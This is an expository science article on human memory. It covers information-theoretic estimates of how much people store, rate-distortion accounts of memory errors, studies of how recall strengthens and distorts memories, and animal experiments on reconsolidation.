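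Brady and colleagues turned these scores into bits with a method devised by the psychologist Thomas Landauer. The method assumes that memory gives every picture a random code and fails only when two pictures get the same one. Codes of 13.8 bits allow about 14,000 possibilities. With 2,500 in use, a new picture has roughly a 16% chance of getting a code that is already taken. The person must then guess and is wrong half the time, which gives about 8% errors, close to the observed rate. The harder comparisons needed two more bits for the particular object and two for its state, or 17.8 bits in total.

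This is a minimum. The codes are like addresses and don't describe how the brain represents a picture, and a more demanding test might have revealed more detail. But it is tiny compared with the input. At the rate Koch and colleagues estimated, about 30 million bits pass down one optic nerve in three seconds. Even if people stored a thousand times as much as the test required, each record would be about 2 kilobytes, smaller than most thumbnail images, and a great many different photographs would have to share the same record.

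Experiments on "change blindness" suggest that the loss can be drastic. In one, an experimenter asked a pedestrian for directions, and two people carried a door between them. During the interruption, a different person took the experimenter's place, and pedestrians often failed to notice. They had presumably seen the first face clearly, but they may have kept no detail that distinguished it from the second. They may also have kept such details and never compared the two faces. People do much better in the picture experiments partly because choosing between two pictures forces a comparison.

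### How large is the store?

Landauer also estimated how much people remember altogether. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) describes several of his methods. He worked from scores on picture tests, at 10 to 14 bits a picture, and from the number of words that Stanford students knew, at 30 to 50 bits a word. All the estimates were around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. When critics challenged the figure, he replied with *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). The distinction in the title is right, because people may be able to store more than they do.

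Other estimates start from the size of the warehouse or from the speed of deliveries, and they disagree wildly.

| What the estimate measures | Bits | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| What people can show they remember (Landauer) | 10^9 | Test scores reveal how much is in memory |
| The most a person could take in over 100 years (Zheng and Meister) | 3 × 10^10 | 10 bits a second, day and night |
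| The strengths of all the brain's connections (Zheng and Meister) | 5 × 10^14 | 10^14 connections, each holding 5 bits independently |
| All nerve impulses in a lifetime (an older bound that Mollica and Piantadosi mention) | 10^20 | Every impulse adds to memory |

Zheng and Meister's lifetime figure of just under 4 gigabytes assumes a learning rate of 10 bits a second. They describe this as the card champion's pace, but the champion's rate was 17.7 bits a second, which would give about 7 gigabytes. This difference is small compared with others in the table, where the capacity of the connections is 500,000 times Landauer's figure.

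The figure of 5 bits per connection comes from anatomy. Bartol and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked in rat hippocampus for places where one nerve fibre makes two connections, or synapses, with the same branch of another cell. Both synapses have received the same signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets it. The pairs were so alike that the team estimated 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits. Samavat and colleagues (2024) reanalysed synapses from the same region with a different method and found 24 sizes and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. The two estimates are close, but both come from one part of a rat's brain, and a synapse that could take 24 sizes need not use them to store memories. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* notes that not all synapses necessarily contribute to memory, and argues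 for Landauer's approach because it avoids this guesswork.

Estimates of visual input and storage capacity don't settle whether the brain has to discard most of its input to avoid running out of room. If each eye sends 10 million bits a second for 16 hours a day, a store of 5 × 10^14 bits would fill in about 14 months. If only 10,000 bits a second reach the visual cortex, filling the same store would take about 2,400 years. The evidence that the brain discards so much has to come from what people can and can't remember.

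Storage space may not be the brain's main constraint. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that communication between neurons uses 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex, so a brain with plenty of space would still save energy by sending and recording less. Extensive knowledge can also take up little storage. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of English takes about 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it for word meanings. Learning it over 18 years requires about 1,900 bits a day, which would take just over three minutes at 10 bits a second. Their estimate for meaning assumes 300 dimensions of meaning at 1 bit each for 40,000 words, and their estimates of the total range from 0.8 million to 41 million bits.

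### The fewest bits for a permitted error

If a brain is going to store less than it receives, how little can it get away with? Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, gives the answer for any choice of what counts as an error. Zhou, Noh and colleagues (2025), in *A compressed code for memory discrimination*, write it as

R(D) = the smallest I(X;Y) for which the distortion is at most D

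Here X is the original, Y is what comes back from the record, and I(X;Y) is the information Y carries about X, which equals H(X) − H(X|Y). The distortion is the average error, measured on a scale the user chooses. R(D) is the fewest bits per item that any recording method can use while keeping the distortion at or below D.

For a quantity that follows a bell curve with variance σ², and with errors measured by their average square, the formula is

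R = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

Suppose men's heights vary around 175 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, so that σ² is 49. Someone who wants to remember heights to within a typical error of 3.5 cm needs D = 12.25. The ratio σ²/D is then 4, and half its base-2 logarithm is 1, so they need 1 bit per man. Halving the error to 1.75 cm takes one more bit, as does every further halving. Someone who tolerates an error of 7 cm needs no bits, because they can answer "175" every time.

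The formula gives a limit, and reaching that limit requires encoding many heights together. Someone who records each man's height separately with a single bit can only note whether he is above or below average, which gives a typical error of about 4.2 cm at best.

The theory also predicts the direction of the errors. With one bit per man, even the best possible record returns, on average, a height that has moved a quarter of the way towards 175 cm. A man of 189 cm is remembered as about 185.5 cm, and a short man is remembered as taller than he was. With two bits the shift is only a sixteenth, and the tall man is remembered as about 188 cm. Pulling the extremes towards the average introduces a systematic error but reduces the total error, because a hazy record that suggests a very tall man is more likely to have come from a fairly tall one.

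### Mistakes that compression predicts

Several groups have used this theory to explain human memory. Bates and Jacobs (2020), in *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, argue that a system with limited capacity should use prior knowledge of the world and keep the details that matter for the current task. This implies that people who try to remember more objects should remember each one less precisely, and that common things should be easier to store than rare ones.

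The bell-curve example is too simple for a story or a chess position, because the average of many chess positions is meaningless. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, replaced the average with a generative model, a system that has learned what typical examples look like and can produce new ones. They trained such models on chess games, text and hand-drawn sketches. Someone who knows chess can store a position from a real game in fewer bits, because much of it is predictable. That knowledge should help much less with randomly scattered pieces, which lack those patterns. The text model is relevant to a familiar laboratory mistake, in which people who study "bed", "rest", "awake" and "dream" later remember "sleep", although it wasn't on the list. Storing the list as roughly "words about sleeping" saves bits and produces this error.

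Labels can have a similar effect. Xie and Alanwar describe an old experiment in which people studied a drawing of two circles joined by a bar. Those who saw it labeled "eyeglasses" later redrew it more like eyeglasses, and those who saw it labeled "dumbbell" redrew it more like a dumbbell. If they stored mostly the label, they had to reconstruct the shape from what they knew about glasses or dumbbells.

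In *GENESIS*, D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues (2026) built a system with a cortex-like part that learns what things usually look like and a hippocampus-like part that helps to find particular episodes. They fed it coloured handwritten digits and varied the capacity of the cortex-like part from 0 to 8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At high capacity, the system reproduced each digit almost perfectly, including the quirks of the handwriting. As capacity fell, its reproductions of different red sixes looked more and more like one standard red six. Like people, the system was worse at recognising stored digits when the list was longer, and it was worse still when the hippocampus-like part had little capacity.

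The drift towards a standard six follows fairly directly from the design, though, because the system stores the digit's identity and colour separately from its handwriting, and the experimenters compressed only the handwriting. So the simulation shows that limited capacity is enough to produce this kind of error. To find out whether limited capacity is also why people make such errors, researchers would have to test whether the model predicts which particular memories go wrong.

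Zhou and colleagues came closer to that test. They used data from earlier studies in which people saw photographs of everyday objects and later had to distinguish the originals from very similar ones, across 1,152 pairs. For each pair, Zhou's team calculated how much information various neural networks lost in compressing one picture into the other. People found the pairs with greater loss easier to tell apart, presumably because the two pictures had less in common. People did worse on pictures from which compression removed the most information per unit of error, both immediately and a week later.

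The relationship was modest, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.40 for networks that process what pictures look like and 0.09 to 0.19 for networks that process their meaning. There was no reliable relationship for β-VAEs, which are trained to reproduce single pictures. This is a problem for *GENESIS*, which uses this type of network for both of its parts. Compression may well be the right idea and this type of network the wrong way to model it.

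Nagy, Orbán and Wu (2025) add a reason to keep some memories in detail. D'Alessandro and colleagues summarise their proposal as saying that semantic memory learns the regularities of the world, while episodic memory preserves surprising experiences in a fairly raw form. This fits the mathematics, since existing knowledge can't fill in a surprising event. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because a vivid memory of something odd and a vague memory of something ordinary both support it. A good test would measure how surprising an event was before testing how well people remember it.

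### People who seem to forget nothing

Some human memories are lossless. The card champion recalled the order of a whole pack after five minutes, and a different order would have produced a different answer. An actor playing Hamlet learns more than 11,000 words by heart. But these originals are small and made of separate symbols. At 5 characters a word and 1 bit a character, Hamlet's part comes to about 57,000 bits, or 7 kilobytes. The actor can also correct mistakes against the script, which nobody can do with memories of last summer.

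An experiment with image-generating software, though not a test of human memory, shows how a system that first stores the gist can later reach exact recall, given enough practice and capacity. In *From Gist to Verbatim*, Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on memory to make an image generator reproduce one picture. Early in training, the generator produced varied pictures with the right sort of subject. It reproduced the exact image only much later. On their measures, errors in meaning halved about 21 times sooner than errors in surface appearance. When the picture was very unlike what the generator could already produce, the gist stage could weaken or disappear.

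Photographic memory would be a more serious counterexample, because it would mean storing a whole scene at a glance, but Zheng and Meister find the evidence for it weak. In the strongest case, reported in 1970, a woman saw two patterns of 10,000 random dots on different days, one with each eye. Each pattern looks meaningless alone, but a shape stands out in depth when the two are combined. She reportedly saw the shape by combining one pattern with her memory of the other. She had looked at each pattern for two minutes, so she would have needed to absorb nearly 100 bits a second. No supporting reports followed. Zheng and Meister also discuss an artist who paints detailed cityscapes after a helicopter flight. He gets some details of the buildings wrong, and even painting 1,000 buildings correctly, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, would require absorbing only about 4 bits a second over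 a 45-minute viewing.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what day of the week almost any date since their youth fell on and what they did that day, but they also form false memories. *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (Patihis, Frenda and colleagues, 2013) compared 20 of them with 38 people of similar age and sex. After studying word lists, both groups remembered words that hadn't been there. After a slideshow and a misleading account of it, the people with exceptional memories made more false reports than the others. They were also just as likely to say that they had seen footage of a plane crash, although no such footage exists.

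The groups were small, and these people don't excel at remembering word lists and slideshows, so the study doesn't rule out that they remember their own days without loss. But their accuracy on dates isn't evidence that they do. A 20-word summary takes about 100 bits, so forty years of daily summaries would take less than 200 kilobytes. Someone who remembered only these summaries could answer nearly every question a researcher can check, but would have lost most of what they saw on any given afternoon.

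## What recall does to everyday memories

If Maguire and colleagues are right that repeated retrieval degrades a lossy memory, the memories people recall often should decay faster than those they rarely recall, and people should remember their favourite stories worst.

Researchers can test how recall affects later memory without knowing what happens in the brain. They have people recall some things more often than others, then check the answers against the original. Recalling something usually helps people remember more of it later, though it may also strengthen their mistakes.

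### 180 objects on a grid

Bridge and Paller (2012), in *Neural Correlates of Reactivation and Retrieval-Induced Distortion*, taught 12 people the locations of 180 objects on a computer screen so they could measure errors finely. Each object had its own spot in an area about 16 cm square. Participants learned 20 objects at a time, dragging each to where they thought it belonged and then seeing its true position, until they had placed it within 3.9 cm twice in a row. After a 15-minute break, they placed all 180 without feedback and missed by 3.59 cm on average, compared with about 8 cm for random clicking.

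The next day, participants placed 120 of the objects again, still without feedback. They looked at another 30 without moving them, and didn't see the last 30. On the third day they placed all 180.

Recall helped participants, who on the third day were more accurate with the objects they had placed the day before than with those they had skipped. But they also seemed to be remembering their own earlier answers. The 120 objects ended up 4.92 cm on average from their true positions and only 3.59 cm from where the same person had put them on the second day. For 69% of these objects, the second-day position was nearer than the true one. This bias toward the second-day position was no stronger for objects that participants had placed badly that day.

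Bridge and Paller also recorded electrical activity from the scalp during the second day's test. Between 400 and 700 milliseconds after an object appeared, the voltage was more positive if the person was about to place it accurately. Between 700 and 1,000 milliseconds, it was more positive if the person would put the object near the same spot again the next day. The voltage in neither period predicted how close the next day's placement would be to the true position. Bridge and Paller think the later signal reflects the brain storing what it has just retrieved, including any errors.

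The pull could also come from an error in what people first learned. Suppose someone learned on the first day that the teapot belonged 4 cm to the left of its true position, and can place it within about 1 cm of wherever they think it belongs. Their placements on the second and third days will be within 2 cm of each other and 3 to 5 cm from the true position, even if recall has no effect on memory. The later brain signal doesn't rule this out, because it might only mark firm memories, which produce the same answer twice whether or not they are right. Bridge and Paller similarly acknowledge that the memory may have deteriorated before the second day's test, which then gave people practice at the wrong position. They also can't tell whether recall altered the old memory or added a new one beside it.

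Tambini, Berners-Lee and Davachi (2017), in *Brief targeted memory reactivation during the awake state enhances memory stability*, found the same pull with 23 people and 18 objects. A day after learning, people put the object closer to where they had placed it just after learning than to its true position in 73.6% of trials. On the first day, the researchers had flashed some of the objects for a twentieth of a second during a dull word task. People later placed the flashed objects closer to their own first answers than they did the other objects, but not reliably closer to the true positions. The flashes seem to have stabilised whatever version of the memory each person already had.

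### Photographs from the wrong tour

St. Jacques and Schacter (2013), in *Modifying Memory*, studied the question outside the laboratory. They sent 42 people round two adjoining museums at Harvard, each wearing a camera that took a photograph every 15 seconds. The tour had 32 parts with six stops each, such as a display case or a video. Its two versions differed in two of the six stops in each part.

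Two days later, participants watched short sequences of photographs from three-quarters of the parts. After each sequence, they saw a photograph of a stop they had not visited, from the other version, and judged whether it was related. Some sequences were out of order, which should make them weaker reminders. After two more days, participants looked at pairs of photographs and said whether they had visited both stops. A second experiment, with 41 people, tested single photographs and weakened some reminders by using pictures taken from a different height or angle.

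| Reminder two days after the tour | "Yes" to visited stops | "Yes" to stops from the other tour |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: photographs in the right order | 77% | 64% |
| Experiment 1: photographs out of order | 71% | 59% |
| Experiment 1: none | 65% | 38% |
| Experiment 2: own photographs | 80% | 52% |
| Experiment 2: none, tested with own photographs | 72% | 29% |
| Experiment 2: photographs from another angle | 58% | 44% |
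| Experiment 2: none, tested with photographs from another angle | 53% | 28% |

Reminders made people better at recognising stops they had visited and much worse at rejecting stops they hadn't. In the first experiment, the gap between true and false recognition shrank from 27 points without a reminder to 13 with a good one.

Most of the rise in false recognition may have little to do with reactivation, though. Participants saw misleading photographs only for the parts of the tour that they were reminded of, so those photographs may have looked familiar two days later. St. Jacques and Schacter therefore rely on the comparison between good and weak reminders, since both came with a misleading photograph. After the scores without a reminder are subtracted, the difference is 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. In the second experiment, the difference was reliable only among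 people who reported a much stronger sense of reliving the tour with their own photographs. The gain in true recognition can't be credited to recall alone either, because the reminders showed people the stops again, so they were restudying as well as recalling.

Other studies have also found that reminders can both strengthen and distort memories. Daviddi, Mastroberardino and colleagues (2022), in *Remembering a Virtual Museum Tour*, had 26 people explore the Louvre on a computer. A reminder raised correct recognition of the artworks from 52% to 79%. But when people saw a new artwork straight after a reminder, they later mistook it for part of the tour 35% of the time, compared with 13% for artworks they had never seen. This mistake was more likely when the reminder showed an artwork they remembered vividly. St Jacques, Olm and Schacter (2013), in *Neural mechanisms of reactivation-induced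 updating that enhance and distort memory*, used brain scans and also linked the vividness of reliving to both true and false memories. According to *Modifying memory for a museum tour in older adults*, both the improvement and the distortion are weaker in old age. Vivid recall therefore doesn't protect against false additions, and may make them more likely.

### Stop or yield

Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about what such additions do to the original memory. The argument started with the misinformation effect, in which people who hear something false about an event later report it as part of the event. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues, people saw a car at a stop sign and then answered a question that mentioned a yield sign. Many later said they had seen a yield sign. Loftus thought this suggested that the new information could replace the old.

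Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza objected in 1985 that the result would look the same even if nobody's memory had changed. Suppose 40 out of 100 witnesses remember the stop sign and 60 don't. Asked to choose between a stop sign and a yield sign, the 60 guess and half are right, so 70 witnesses answer correctly. Now suppose a misleading question has mentioned a yield sign, and 30 of the 60 remember this and choose "yield". The other 30 guess and half are right, so only 55 witnesses answer correctly. The score has dropped by 15 points although all 40 original memories are intact.

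McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test so that people chose between the original item and one that nobody had mentioned, such as a no-entry sign. Remembering "yield" doesn't help with this choice, so if the original memories are intact, 70 of the 100 witnesses should be right with or without the misleading question. If the question had erased 20 of the 40 memories, 80 witnesses would have to guess, and only 60 of the 100 would be right. In their experiments, misled people did about as well as the others.

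This is strong evidence against wholesale replacement, although so much guessing could mask a small loss. It also fits the museum studies, where people recognised more of the stops they had visited but also accepted false ones. They had lost the knowledge of which pictures came from the tour. Warnings can sometimes help people recover that knowledge. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* reports that warning people after they had encountered misinformation made them less likely to accept it in a recognition test, which would be hard to explain if the misinformation had overwritten the original memory.

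Results with faces are harder for McCloskey and Zaragoza to explain. In *Perceptual comparisons induce lasting and generalizing changes to face memory reports*, people compared a face they remembered with a similar one, and their later recall of the first face shifted towards the second, even when the researchers prompted them with a cue they had not practised with. A blend of the two faces looks more like a changed memory than a mix-up about sources. But the shift is an average, so some of it could come from people sometimes recalling the second face instead of the first.

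### Retelling a story

The best-known evidence that retelling damages a memory comes from a 1932 book by the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett. He asked people to read a Native American folktale, "The War of the Ghosts", and to reproduce it repeatedly, at increasing intervals. Their versions became shorter and more conventional, and they dropped, altered or invented details.

Bartlett's method can't show that retelling caused the changes, because time was passing too. Separating the two requires a comparison group that doesn't retell the story. Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, used a recording of the same folktale and assigned students either to practise recalling it or only to listen. Recall practice both strengthened and distorted students' memory of the story, and so did a night's sleep.

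The evidence consistently shows that trying to recall something slows forgetting more than rereading it does. Schacter, in *Memory Sins in Applied Settings* (2022), writes that rereading typically gives a small advantage after five minutes, which disappears or reverses after two days or a week. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* cites a meta-analysis in which the advantage of testing over restudy was 0.41 standard deviations when the final test came within a day and 0.69 when it came later. The benefit can last for 8 to 24 months. Quizzes in school science and history classes also improved results in exams a month or two after the class tests.

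Schacter also describes three patients with an unusual condition in which memories are normal after half an hour but fade abnormally fast over the following days. When the patients recalled a story soon after hearing it, they were no longer at a disadvantage a day later. Recalling it again two weeks after hearing it helped them at four weeks.

The evidence from people with highly superior autobiographical memory is more speculative. In a study that Schacter discusses, they remembered no more than other people about events a week earlier, but much more about events a month, a year or ten years earlier. They also scored higher on a measure of obsessive tendencies, and the researchers suggested that they may habitually rehearse their past. If so, the people who recall their lives the most also forget them the least, which is the opposite of what we would expect if recall wore memories down.

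### A quarter of the tour

Retrieval practice studies mostly use word lists and textbook passages. Few studies have checked how accurately people recall real events, because researchers usually don't know exactly what happened. Diamond, Armson and Levine (2020), in *The Truth Is Out There*, got around this problem by staging the events. Some participants took a 30-minute audio-guided art tour and described it two days later. Others were hospital staff recalling a standard mask-fitting procedure from months or years earlier.

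The researchers found that 93–95% of the details they could check were right. Accuracy did not fall with age or delay, though the number of details did. People recalled at most about 25% of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Past Events Retain Remarkable Fidelity as We Age*. Neuroskeptic (2020) adds in *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory* that participants gave more than 50 details each about the art tour, so a typical account would have contained about three errors. Before learning the results, 68 memory researchers read a description of the method and guessed how many of the details would be right. Their median guess was 40%.

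The researchers were probably thinking of experiments designed to produce errors. Diamond points out in TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory?* that the staged events involved no misinformation, leading questions or similar events to confuse them with. They were also unusual, and people may remember unusual events better than an ordinary breakfast.

The form of the test matters at least as much. People describing a tour in their own words can leave out whatever they are unsure of, whereas Bridge and Paller's participants had to place every object and the museum visitors had to answer about every photograph. Scoring matters too. Someone who remembers a teapot 5 cm from its true position has made an average error on the grid task, but would be right to say it was "somewhere near the top left". People can therefore be about 94% accurate in conversation and still make the errors that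 Bridge and Paller measured.

Diamond's team compared short delays with long ones but did not vary how often people recalled the events, so their results can't show what repeated recall does. The results do show that ordinary forgetting mostly removes details without replacing them with false ones.

### Bread helps, cherries suffer

Recalling one memory can also make a related one harder to recall. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* describes the standard experiment. People study pairs such as FOOD–BREAD, FOOD–CHERRY and DRINKS–SCOTCH, then practise recalling only some of them from prompts such as "FOOD–B__". In the final test they do best on BREAD, but they do worse on CHERRY than on SCOTCH, although they practised neither.

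This is called retrieval-induced forgetting, and it is one of the field's more reliable findings. Murayama, Miyatsu and colleagues (2014) reviewed the evidence in a meta-analysis, *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval*. In *On the reliability of retrieval-induced forgetting*, Rowland, Bates and DeLosh (2014) reproduced the effect with students and again with a more varied group on the internet. In the experiments in *Initial retrieval shields against retrieval-induced forgetting* (Racsmány and Keresztes, 2015), memory for the cherries got worse when people recalled the bread but not when they studied it again. Researchers still disagree about why. According to *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, the brain may actively suppress the competing words, the strengthened word may interfere with recalling them, or practice may change the mental context in which people search their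 memory.

The same effect could operate in conversation. A family that always tells the story of the lost passport may find it harder to remember the rest of that holiday. But the unpractised memories, like the cherries, are not necessarily lost, and partial recall can even bring related memories back. In the experiments in *The critical importance of timing of retrieval practice*, people who waited two hours, two days or seven days before recalling some of the items later remembered more of the others than people who did not do this practice. One explanation is that after a long gap, recalling a few items brings back the setting in which people learned the rest. Recalling part of connected material, such as a passage of prose, can also help people remember the rest. Oliva and Storm (2022) confirmed this benefit in *Examining the effect size and duration of retrieval-induced facilitation*,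 but found it somewhat smaller than the 9–11% first reported.

Recalling part of a set of memories is therefore most likely to harm the rest when the person learned the set recently and its parts have little to do with one another. Most holiday memories don't meet these conditions by the time people tell stories about them.

### Does each recall cost something?

By the third day of Bridge and Paller's study, participants had recalled the 120 objects once more than the 30 they had skipped, and they placed the 120 closer to their true positions. If each recall steadily wore a memory down, the 120 should have been further off.

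*Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition* (Nadel, Campbell and Ryan, 2007) reports on a longer series of recalls. Twelve middle-aged people described 12 events from their own lives, all at least two years old, once a week for five weeks. Their accounts grew longer and more detailed over the first three sessions and then levelled off. Each time, people also repeated a larger share of the details from the previous session. The added detail did not come just from getting used to the interviewer, because people gave no more detail about events they first described at the end of the month than about events they described only at the beginning.

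Nobody could check these accounts, so some of the added details may have been invented. But people can remember more at a later attempt without inventing anything. In *Decoding episodic autobiographical memory in naturalistic virtual reality*, 30 people experienced 30 events in virtual reality. They recalled an average of 16.1 events straight away, 16.5 after a week and 16.1 after a month, but only about 11 events per person were recalled at all three tests. Since the totals hardly changed, people must have recalled some events that they had missed earlier.

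Errors persist from one recall to the next, but they don't seem to multiply. In *The effect of response modality on witness statements*, witnesses recalled an event twice. The second time, they repeated 67% of the correct details from their first account and 55% of the incorrect ones, and new errors made up only 5% of what they said. Two recalls are too few to rule out slow drift over a lifetime, and drift does occur. Tambini's participants placed the objects twice on the second day, and the second placements were slightly further from the true positions than the first, but not reliably further from the participants' own original answers.

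Even if recall doesn't wear memories down evenly, it may change their content. In *Feature-specific reaction times reveal a semanticisation of memories over time* (2021), Lifanov, Linde-Domingo and Wimber had people learn pairs of verbs and pictures, then either recall the pictures six times or look at them again. Two days later, the researchers timed answers to questions about meaning (was it a living thing?) and appearance (was it a photograph or a drawing?). People who had practised recall answered the questions about meaning 290 milliseconds faster than those about appearance, compared with 83 milliseconds faster for people who had looked at the pictures again.

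Practising recall mostly sped up access to meaning, from 2.66 to 2.34 seconds. People who had practised were also slightly quicker on appearance, at 2.63 seconds against 2.74, so recall did not seem to strip away the look of things. People remember the gist better than the details because recall strengthens it more, while details that nobody brings to mind fade at the ordinary rate. General knowledge can fill the gaps. *A Toaster in the Bathroom* describes people who, when they forgot where an out-of-place object had been, tended to put it in the room where it would normally belong.

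John Dean, a White House lawyer under President Nixon, testified at length and with great confidence about conversations during the Watergate scandal. The White House had secretly taped those conversations. Nadel and colleagues describe how the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with the published transcripts and found that Dean had got most of the particulars wrong but was right about who knew what and who had done what.

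## Reconsolidation in animals, and when a reminder triggers it

Bridge and Paller's grid experiment left open whether recall had altered the old memories. Researchers can approach this question more directly in animals by interfering with the brain just after a reminder, to see whether a previously stable memory has become vulnerable.

### A sound, then a seizure

Misanin, Miller and Lewis tried this in 1968 with electroconvulsive shock, a current through the head that causes a seizure. They trained rats to fear a sound. A day later, they played the sound again and applied the current immediately afterwards, and the rats no longer feared the sound, according to National Geographic's *Shocking Memories Away* (2013). Rats that received the current without hearing the sound stayed afraid.

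Under the consolidation view that prevailed at the time, a day-old memory should have survived the current whether or not the rats had just heard the sound. Nader (2003) sets out an alternative in which a memory is either active or inactive. An active memory lasts for seconds to hours and can be disrupted, while an inactive one lasts for days to weeks and is safe from disruption. A reminder makes an old memory active again, so it can be disrupted much like a new one.

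The evidence was weak from the start. *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation* (Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten, 2022) lists two failures to repeat the 1968 result, by Dawson and McGaugh in 1969 and by Elahi, Hong and Ploski in 2020. Because the current passed through the whole head, the result also gives little idea of where in the brain the vulnerable trace might be.

### Anisomycin in the amygdala

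Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000) revived the idea with a more precise tool in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*. They used anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that seems to store the link between a tone and a shock. Anisomycin in the amygdala shortly after training was already known to prevent a lasting fear memory. They wanted to find out whether it could also disrupt a memory that had already consolidated.

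Researchers trained rats to associate a tone with a shock, and later played the tone without the shock as a reminder. Immediately afterwards, they infused anisomycin into the amygdala of some rats and a drug-free solution into that of others. In later tests, the rats given anisomycin froze less when they heard the tone.

| What the rats received | Fear of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|
| Reminder 1 day after training, then anisomycin at once | Impaired on later tests |
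| Reminder 14 days after training, then anisomycin at once | Impaired on later tests |
| Anisomycin without a reminder | Intact |
| Reminder, then anisomycin six hours later | Intact |
| Reminder, then anisomycin at once, with a test about four hours later | Intact |

Anisomycin didn't weaken the memory in rats that had no reminder, which suggests that it hadn't simply damaged the amygdala. It also had no effect when given six hours after the reminder, which shows that the vulnerable period ends. In the early test, the treated rats still recognised the tone and froze, so the drug hadn't just disabled the behaviour. That test also suggests that after a reminder the trace keeps working for some hours, then fails unless the cells make the proteins that secure it.

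It is harder to rule out that anisomycin blocked the consolidation of something new the rats learned during the reminder, such as a fear of the chamber where they heard the tone. But if the drug had blocked only new learning, the rats should have kept their old fear of the tone and gone on freezing when they heard it.

Nader and colleagues used the name "reconsolidation" for the process that the drug had interrupted. The name rests partly on parallels between newly learned and recently reactivated memories, which Lee, Nader and Schiller (2017) lay out in *An update on memory reconsolidation updating*. Drugs, electroconvulsive shock and competing learning can all impair a memory soon after learning and again soon after a reminder. Some compounds, such as strychnine after initial learning, can strengthen it. None of these treatments works after a long enough delay.

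The parallels show that a memory reactivated by a reminder and a new memory respond similarly to treatment, but not that the treated rats had lost the memory trace. Only attempts to bring the fear back could test that.

### From receptors to new proteins

Researchers have since tried to work out what happens in the cells between the reminder and the making of new proteins. The tone's signal reaches the cells of the amygdala as glutamate, a chemical messenger that acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors pass the signal on quickly, which helps produce the freezing. NMDA receptors let calcium into the cell, which can start longer-lasting changes.

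In 2006 Ben Mamou, Gamache and Nader blocked either NMDA or AMPA receptors in the amygdala before reminding rats of a fear memory. With the NMDA receptors blocked, the rats froze as usual, but anisomycin given afterwards no longer caused amnesia. With the AMPA receptors blocked, the rats froze much less, but anisomycin still caused amnesia. A reminder can therefore make a memory vulnerable even when the animal freezes little, and can fail to do so when the animal freezes normally.

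The next stage is destabilisation, which seems to involve partly dismantling the connection between two cells. Fear training moves extra AMPA receptors into the connections that carry the tone's signal. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes work by Monfils and colleagues in which a reminder increased phosphorylation of these receptors, a chemical change that may mark the connection as unstable. A second tone an hour later reversed the increase. Cells also break down some of their proteins after a reminder, and drugs that block this breakdown reduce the amnesia that protein synthesis inhibitors cause. This makes sense if the inhibitors cause amnesia by preventing cells from rebuilding what they have broken down, because blocking the breakdown would leave less to rebuild.

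Kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate to them, then carry the signal towards the machinery that makes proteins. In *On the destabilization of maladaptive memory*, Radiske, Cahill and colleagues (2024) summarise a study by Shi and colleagues in which mice learned to associate a place with cocaine. A reminder increased phosphorylation of the protein P70S6K, a target of the kinase complex mTORC1, in the hippocampus and in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Inhibiting mTORC1 and P70S6K after the reminder prevented the memory from restabilising.

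According to one proposal, the reminder places a molecular tag on the connections that hold the old memory, which marks them for repair. The tag would make these connections unstable and also capture the new proteins that stabilise them again. Whatever the mechanism, a reminder can destabilise memories selectively. Doyère and colleagues trained rats to fear two tones, reminded them of one and gave them a drug that interferes with a kinase pathway. The rats lost much of their fear of the reminded tone and kept their fear of the other. When researchers in a later study trained rats on two cues presented together, a reminder of one cue made the fear of the other vulnerable as well.

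Some steps in this argument are weak. Anisomycin can kill cells, can alter chemical signalling between neurons, and may directly change neurons' electrical activity. It can also increase the production of some proteins by blocking others that limit it. The controls without a reminder rule out general poisoning, but not a side effect that harms only recently active neurons. Schroyens and colleagues also point out that researchers have credited a wide range of other treatments with blocking reconsolidation, including toxins and drugs that act on serotonin, cannabinoid, histamine and opioid receptors. Often nobody has specified how the treatment would interfere with protein production.

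### Old memories and strong ones

Most of these experiments use young memories, and the effect becomes less dependable as memories age. Nader, Schafe and LeDoux found amnesia whether the reminder came 1 day or 14 days after training. Milekic and Alberini (2002) also gave rats anisomycin after a reminder, but the drug impaired memories that were 2 or 7 days old and not those that were 14 or 28 days old.

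Schroyens and colleagues list more of these age limits. Medaka fish lost 3-day-old memories but not 7-day-old ones, and mice lost 21-day-old memories but not 56-day-old ones. Other researchers reminded rats after 3, 15 or 45 days and found no effect of age. The studies used different animals, tasks and drugs, so the limits needn't agree exactly, but nobody could use them to predict whether a 30-day-old memory in a new experiment would be vulnerable.

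Gräff and colleagues (2014) found a chemical difference that may help explain why old memories resist change. In mice, extinction soon after a reminder produced a lasting reduction in fear when the memory was a day old, but not when it was a month old. Recalling the day-old memory altered HDAC2 in the hippocampus. This enzyme helps keep certain genes quiet by removing acetyl groups from the proteins that DNA winds around. The alteration weakened HDAC2's influence, and genes that cells need to change their connections became more active. Recalling the month-old memory didn't have this effect.

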